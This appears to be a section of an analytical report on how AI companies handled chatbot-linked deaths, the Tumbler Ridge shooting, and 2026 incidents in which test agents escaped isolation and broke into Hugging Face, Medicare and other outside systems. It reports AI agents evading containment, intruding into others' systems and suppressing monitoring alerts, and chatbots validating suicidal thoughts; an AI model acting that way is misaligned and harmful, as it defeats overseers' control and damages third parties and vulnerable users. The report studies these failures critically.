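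A company being sued can still describe a weakness in its model and the fix without conceding that the weakness caused a particular death, and a jury may think better of the company for doing so. But although lawyers can tell a chief executive exactly which sentence might cost money, nobody can say how much employees would learn from it.

### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Google had recently rehired the founders and licensed Character.AI's technology. Garcia alleged that Sewell had become dependent on one of the characters and that the product was unsafe for children. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* describes a letter in which a group of prosecutors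 said that Sewell had discussed suicide with the chatbot before he died. Those discussions don't show whether he would have lived if he had never used it, which is much of what a trial would have had to decide.

Character.AI said publicly that it was heartbroken and announced new protections, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In court, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. Character.AI's public and legal positions are compatible, but employees could see that the company accepted a duty to protect teenagers better while denying that a parent could sue over what its chatbot had told their child.

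In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those against Google. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. At this point in a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then allow the suit, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

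The company made its largest change in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. These conversations were its main product, so it gave up more than it would have by adding a filter or a warning. Schein would expect employees to take the change seriously for that reason. They could also see that it came a year after the lawsuit and five months after the ruling, when regulators were asking questions. An employee who had worried about teenagers all along might have concluded that the company gave that worry little weight until outsiders shared it.

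In January 2026, Character.AI and Google reportedly agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement can spare families years of litigation, but it also means that no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no employee will have to testify about what people at the company knew. There is very little public evidence of what Character.AI's staff thought of the lawsuits or the settlement.

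### OpenAI and Adam Raine

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

OpenAI published a blog post the same day acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. This was a learning response, and a fairly brave one, because the Raines' complaint was about months of conversation. But the weakness had already come up two and a half years earlier, when Microsoft blamed long conversations for the hostility of Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

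Altman was even blunter in a September interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He guessed that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide, and said OpenAI probably hadn't saved their lives. Few lawyers would have advised him to say this two weeks after the Raines sued. He reached the figure by assuming that roughly 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that 10% of them use ChatGPT, so it doesn't imply that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

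In court that November, however, the company's lawyers denied the allegations. They wrote that, if anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, his injuries came at least partly from his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

If a leader gave this explanation, it would be a blaming response, and the person blamed would be a dead child. But defendants usually list every available argument in their first answer to a complaint, since they may lose the right to raise one they leave out. Employees who know this may not be bothered by it. Others will have noticed that the company, which had attributed the problem to its safeguards in August, attributed it to the boy in November.

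"Unforeseeable" is the hardest word to defend, because Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher, had raised concerns about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020. A month before the filing, OpenAI had also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

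These estimates depend on OpenAI's own methods for detecting rare conversations, so the true numbers could be quite different. They show that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that such conversations were common, but not that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any group of 800 million includes many people who are thinking about suicide. The legal question is what OpenAI could have foreseen before Adam died in April 2025, and its internal records will matter more to that question than the estimates.

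OpenAI also changed the product, introducing parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's may get an alert if the child seems to be in acute distress, but the controls help only families who set them up.

### The suits that followed

More families sued in November 2025, including relatives of people who had died at 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in that month's other suits claimed psychological harm.

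At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the state cases, including the Raines', be coordinated. Most counts put the number of cases at 12, though Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13. Coordination lets one judge handle discovery for all the plaintiffs, which may eventually produce a fuller record of internal warnings than any single family could get. But it is slow, and the cases then had to wait for a trial judge, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then.

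In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while Soelberg's estate claims in federal court that it contributed to his suicide. OpenAI tried to halt the federal case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

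OpenAI also faces suits over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Case | Allegation | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Reported settlement, January 2026 |
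| Raine and the other coordinated cases | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological harm | Judge appointed plaintiffs' lead lawyers, August 2026 |
| Lyons v. OpenAI (Soelberg's estate) | ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide | Judge refused to halt the case, April 2026 |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT enabled a mass shooting | OpenAI again asked for dismissal, November 2026 |
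| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to warn police about a user who later killed eight people | Hearing set for 17 December 2026 |

None of these steps is a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

A suit filed in October 2026 bears on whether OpenAI's changes have worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. Their account has not been tested in court, but if it is right, the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam's death did not help Mathias.

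State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on a single day in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI's public comments on individual cases have become short. After the Wan family sued, a spokesman called their relative's death an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that she had used a model OpenAI has since discontinued. OpenAI did remove the model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the day after she died, but the response also minimises the failure by presenting it as over.

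### The staff who wanted to call the police

In most of these cases, outsiders know little about what employees thought before the death. The exception is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Outsiders know that employees argued about the killer eight months before it.

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought she might commit real violence and urged leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account, and she opened another. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother and six people at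 a school, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting.

OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the police, but said her activity had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The employees' side of the argument comes from unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper, so it is well reported but unproven.

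The plaintiffs make stronger claims, which need more caution. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. In one complaint, the plaintiffs attribute the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

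Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. Bond doesn't report Kwon denying that the investigators had recommended a report. That recommendation is the most embarrassing part of the story for OpenAI, and it may have happened even if the plaintiffs are wrong about Lehane.

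Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a later Wall Street Journal report that suggests the disagreement was general. In the summer of 2025, employees from several departments met to discuss around ten cases and agree on when to tell the police. OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company.

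This is a rare example of Schein's theory in practice. Altman apparently didn't need to attend the meeting, because his lawyers already knew his views and could argue from them. But the account is second-hand, and lawyers have their own professional reasons to care about privacy.

### Was it a bad decision?

The leaders' case for caution in reporting users to the police is stronger than it looks after eight deaths. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction or indulging a fantasy. Suppose investigators review 1,000 such accounts a year and two of the users will attack someone. If they report the 100 most worrying accounts and catch both attackers, they also send the police to 98 other households. If they report only the 20 most worrying and catch one attacker, they send the police to 19 other households but miss the second attacker. These numbers are invented,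 and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones.

OpenAI said that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that they think will report them. But most parents in Tumbler Ridge would presumably accept 79 unnecessary visits to prevent one school shooting. The two groups at the meeting may have agreed about the facts and disagreed about how to weigh these harms. Leaders should make that decision, but they ought to be able to defend it publicly.

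It's also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's information might have led them to take her more seriously, or they might have just added it to her file.

Reason's substitution test is inconclusive here because about a dozen people saw similar material and some of them reached the opposite conclusion. Reviewers taking a blameless approach would ask what those who disagreed had noticed and why it didn't persuade the people in charge.

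Such a review should also include cases that ended well. Some OpenAI staff debated reporting a Texas teenager who had used ChatGPT to role-play attacking his school, but the company's leaders decided not to. He is not known to have hurt anyone. The decision resembles the one about Van Rootselaar, but Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that colleagues will judge it much more kindly because nothing happened afterwards.

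### An apology and a defence

Altman apologised in April in a letter to a local newspaper. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. His apology is much better than most in this report because he gave no excuse and named the specific thing OpenAI had failed to do. His "we" includes both the leaders who decided against reporting the account and the employees who argued for reporting it.

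Sam Altman sent the letter a month after promising it to David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman explained that he, Eby and the town's mayor had agreed to give people time to grieve. In *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" and that OpenAI declined to comment beyond the letter.

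Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November, lawyers for OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits over the shooting. They argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that OpenAI and Altman had no duty to warn the police because neither is a licensed psychotherapist. They added that Van Rootselaar's use had dropped in November 2025 from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

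Altman's letter and his lawyers' brief are compatible, because a person can sincerely regret not doing something that the law didn't require. But employees have to work out which one the company will follow next time. An investigator reviewing a frightening account could reasonably read the letter as an instruction to report it, while a colleague in the legal department might worry that each new report strengthens the impression that the company has accepted a duty.

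OpenAI had also asked for the case to move to British Columbia, where the Apology Act keeps apologies out of court even when they admit fault. OpenAI may not have had the Act in mind, but Altman could probably be more candid in a Canadian newspaper if he knew that a Canadian court would hear the case.

OpenAI has been more willing to express regret than to release documents. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner asked for information about OpenAI's policies and practices in February and ordered the company to produce it in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

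OpenAI also asked the California judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to keep the full chat history sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive material. On 3 December, Corley rejected most of the request. She noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and allowed the parties to hide little more than passages about making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She also said a central question in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and described mental health problems.

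*British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province called the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal review the most important evidence in the case. The logs will show Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT but not what the dozen employees told their leaders in June, which the review records would show.

### What the investigators may have learned

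OpenAI says it has since strengthened its procedures and would refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police if it appeared today. The company thus came to agree with the employees who had urged it to report the account, but only after the shooting. WSOC-TV reported in December that OpenAI still had no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to hurt someone.

Some employees have told reporters they are frustrated by the company's reluctance to share cases with the authorities. This is good evidence that they disagreed with the leaders' decisions about particular users, but only indirect evidence of what they learned from Altman's apology, because Mint doesn't report whether they spoke before or after it.

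Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He left before the Van Rootselaar case, so he can't tell us what the team concluded from it.

Kwon's statement to NPR may have meant more to the current investigators than the apology did. He said they come to work knowing they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives", and he defended them against the suggestion that they don't care about safety. LeCun gave the Galactica team similar support, and people in a distressing job probably need it. But the plaintiffs mainly accused the people who had allegedly overruled the investigators. Kwon defended everyone together, and so avoided saying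 whether the investigators had been right.

The lawsuits also give employees a new reason to hesitate before writing anything down. The investigators' messages from June 2025 may become the plaintiffs' best evidence, so a cautious manager might ask for the next warning by phone. Leaders would then have less written information when they decide, and the employee would have no proof of having warned them.

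## How did leaders respond when AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google each later disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during evaluations.

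The companies were running the tests, so leaders couldn't blame users for what they typed, as they could when Galactica and Grok failed. They could still blame the models or a business partner.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI first responded well, in a way that helped people learn from the attack. It published a technical report, let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and paused some training. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* says the two nonprofits' report helped show how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Executives must have known such findings could embarrass them. Leaders had also publicly approved of the work that employees did to help the investigators, which is relevant to what later happened to two of those employees.

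METR and Redwood had only six days, though, and critics said OpenAI gave METR too little time and access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The investigators themselves called their work "brief". Six days may be enough to establish from the records what the agents did, but it is very little time to find out why nobody stopped them sooner or whether anyone had doubts about the test beforehand.

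OpenAI then reviewed its agents' earlier activity. Around the end of September, it announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Contacting so many suggests that it was not trying to minimise the problem. But OpenAI had been slow to disclose some incidents. According to Nolan, it reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and acknowledged this only after independent researchers revealed the incident. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

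The Australian government also learned only after a delay that OpenAI's agents had breached Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's Jason Kwon admitted in Australia that the company's response had not been good enough, and he was plain about it, much as Altman was in his apology to Tumbler Ridge. Employees would learn more from an account of who knew about the breach and why nobody told the Australians sooner. If an engineer reported the breach promptly and then watched the company say nothing, she might reasonably wonder what her report had achieved.

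### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It published its own account, paused external cyber evaluations, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Schein argues that leaders embed culture partly through how they allocate resources, so he would expect staff to learn more from the reassignment than from the account. Those engineers had to stop other work, so their colleagues could see what Anthropic was willing to postpone.

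Halting the evaluations was also a sacrifice, because a developer uses them to find out how dangerous its model is. But Anthropic chose which facts went into its account. It has since agreed to give METR access that should make its next account easier to check.

Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration. This may be true, but it leaves out why the safety of Meta's test depended on the partner's settings and whether anyone at Meta had checked them. An engineer who had worked on the test could be relieved that the explanation spared her from blame, but she wouldn't learn from it what to do differently.

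Google publicly confirmed its case only after a press report, and any employees who knew about the incident saw it happen in that order. The company may already have told the affected organisation, or been preparing its own statement.

### A warning shot or a predictable accident?

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company called it evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents, and more spending on ways to intervene quickly.

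The description is accurate, and other developers needed the warning. But "no human directed" comes close to a first story in Allspaw's sense, because it leaves out that humans decided which models to test, how to isolate them and who would watch.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, concentrated on those decisions when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and makes several allegations about how it came about:

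- OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while it trains and experiments with models.
- It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.
- By its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

He attributes all this to an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

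No court has tested these claims. Developers have a good reason to remove protections during a test, since they want to know what a model could do if somebody else got around them, but removing them makes isolation and monitoring more important. If the third allegation is right, the escapes before July were small failures of the kind a company should learn from, and it would be very useful to know whether any employee noticed them. If staff reported the signs and managers ignored them, employees learned that such reports don't matter, whereas if nobody saw the signs, OpenAI mainly needed better monitoring.

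Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He listed what the company had done since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support his point about other labs. But other companies' failures don't show whether OpenAI's own test was reasonably safe, because the whole industry could be doing something reckless.

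Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to his complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. He cites its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If prosecutors use a company's count of its own failures against it, executives have a reason to count less carefully. Companies face the same problem when families sue, but here it affects safety research. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, like the error rates in Edmondson's hospitals, because a developer that looked less hard might have found only five.

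Bonta would reply that OpenAI has not been candid enough to deserve much credit. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. Both could be partly right, because a company can publish a lot about some incidents and still withhold others. An employee who investigates incidents would probably know which ones had been withheld.

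### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. As far as is known, Wang was not involved. She had co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

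In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says nobody gave him any details or put anything in writing.

A week later, the three published the letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and colleagues argue that they followed the company's working norms at the time, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The letter and accompanying posts give each person's account of what OpenAI told them, and their response.

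| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and policies for the investigation were still being written |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property |
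| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions were unrelated to raising concerns, that people at OpenAI argue about safety every day, and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ).

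OpenAI also sent its staff a memo on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. In it, a research executive wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The executive added that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Employees therefore heard much the same thing as the public. OpenAI gave NPR a copy, so the executive may have expected outsiders to read it.

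### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. METR declined to comment.

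According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three deny leaking a different story, which The Information published on 1 September, about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it was essential to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

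Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly said something very similar, which the letter quotes. But leaders may be much less comfortable when employees discuss the same worry with outsiders. Balesni was coordinating with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and he says board members and senior executives knew about this work and supported it. Written evidence of their support would help his case a good deal.

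OpenAI has ordinary reasons for saying so little about the dismissals. Companies rarely publish such details because the details could invite a lawsuit or expose the information they were trying to protect. The dismissals were also probably lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting employees who disclose information to an outside safety organisation, but he wouldn't judge whether the dismissals were right until more was known.

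### What counts as a good-faith mistake?

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is close to Reason's just culture, and Wang's account describes the kind of mistake Reason meant. Her phone's mail app combined two inboxes without showing which inbox each message came from. She opened a message from the wrong one and told the executive at once. Many people would have done the same, so she would probably pass Reason's substitution test. If this was all she did, OpenAI broke its own rule when it dismissed her. If its investigators found something worse, it may have applied the rule correctly, but her former colleagues have no way to tell.

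Korbak's case depends on whether the procedure was, in Reason's words, available, workable and correct. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter describes an unprecedented investigation in which the company was making up its policies as it went along. Both may be right, because a rule against sharing secrets can be clear and still leave an engineer unsure whether to answer a particular question from an investigator the company has invited in. Outside investigations depend on quick answers to such questions.

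Dekker would ask who made the decision, because OpenAI investigated its own employees over their dealings with people who were investigating OpenAI. Its leaders may have been fair, but they were poorly placed to convince others of it. They could have asked outsiders, or the board committee that received the letter, to examine the evidence and publish a short finding, without revealing any secrets, on whether the three employees had knowingly broken a rule.

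The secrecy affects the three researchers' reputations, and it may also discourage other employees from helping outside investigators. Suppose an engineer could help an investigator in ten ways, such as explaining a log, recommending a colleague to interview or mentioning an earlier incident, and the company considers one of them a firing offence. An engineer who needs the salary and doesn't know which one is forbidden may do none of them, so the investigation loses the nine useful kinds of help that the engineer could safely have given, as well as the harmful one.

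OpenAI's response can also be seen more favourably. Its leaders wrote that they can't do their work without a high degree of trust. If executives expect researchers to pass secrets to outsiders, they will tell researchers less, which will make it harder for people inside the company to investigate a failure. Some employees may have concluded only that they should be careful with confidential material, which most of them presumably knew already.

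There is little evidence of which lesson employees took. Forlini describes continued debate within the company. Wang, a former employee, wrote that she was hearing of vague rumours inside the company meant to discredit the three, and that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Her account of the rumours is second-hand, and the message is her view of what staff would conclude. No current employee appears to have said publicly whether the dismissals changed how they deal with investigators.

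### The outside assessors

Of the three researchers' fears, the easiest to test was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 12 September, Altman had promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for such evaluations, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

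On 16 November, OpenAI announced that it had chosen four organisations, including METR, for embedded assessments (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

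OpenAI therefore didn't drop METR, and it is letting outsiders study serious questions. The terms are still narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both her and Korbak, who called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

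Apollo's terms limit how OpenAI employees can tell Apollo about a problem, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI approves a list of people who may talk to Apollo's staff. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

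The second restriction is easier to defend than the first. It stops assessors from publishing gossip, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But an assessor who hears that a manager dismissed a warning can't look for it on Slack, the obvious place to check.

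The approved list addresses part of the researchers' complaint, because they had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations. Employees now know whether they are on the list, but those who aren't can't take a concern to Apollo privately, as pilots can to NASA. Employees whose managers would rather they said nothing are the most likely to need that privacy, and they may be the least likely to get approval.

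OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Since the arrangement is a pilot, and Apollo's part of it lasts four months, the company could reasonably start with tight rules and relax them later. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House and didn't mention the pledge.

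### "The time for trial and error is over"

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the week news of the dismissals broke, though no report has connected the two. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

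Robinson criticised iterative deployment, writing that looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) takes the passage from TechCrunch. Robinson attributed the approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted by Mint.

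The second part of Robinson's argument, about scale, is the important one. For example, a developer's models might fail four times a year, each time doing one unit of harm. If the developer learns from every failure, it might cut the number to two. But if its next models can do more, and each failure now does five units of harm, the total still rises from four to ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Robinson's claim can be true even if OpenAI is careful and remembers its lessons, as long as the harm from each failure grows faster than the failures become rarer.

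He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted them to wait to build much more capable models until there is new science on whether models behave well when nobody is watching. He wrote that laboratories should run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with enough redundancy that one human error doesn't lead to a disaster (People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

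Aviation and nuclear power are imperfect examples for Robinson's argument, because both learned a great deal from accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that thousands of people died in the disasters that taught those industries about redundancy. Airlines kept using trial and error but made it less likely that one error would bring down an aircraft, and they had a good idea of what a safe flight looked like. AI developers don't yet understand model safety that well, which is presumably why Robinson asked for new science as well as expertise from other industries.

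The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test, not after a release. A company that stopped iterative deployment would still have to test its models, perhaps for longer. The attack supports Robinson's broader complaint about fixing problems only after they appear, but it is weak evidence against releasing products early.

OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said it was making sure that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The pauses are the strongest part of this reply, because they slow the company down in a race with its competitors. The rest is mostly about finding and correcting problems faster, which would reduce the harm, but Robinson was objecting to an approach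 that depends on finding the problems in time.

His essay directly shows what one well-informed employee thought of OpenAI's culture after the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker evidence of what he learned from the company's response, because he mainly described a habit of rushing from launch to launch that he had seen for years. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be why he left, so a promise to forgive honest mistakes probably wouldn't have kept him there.
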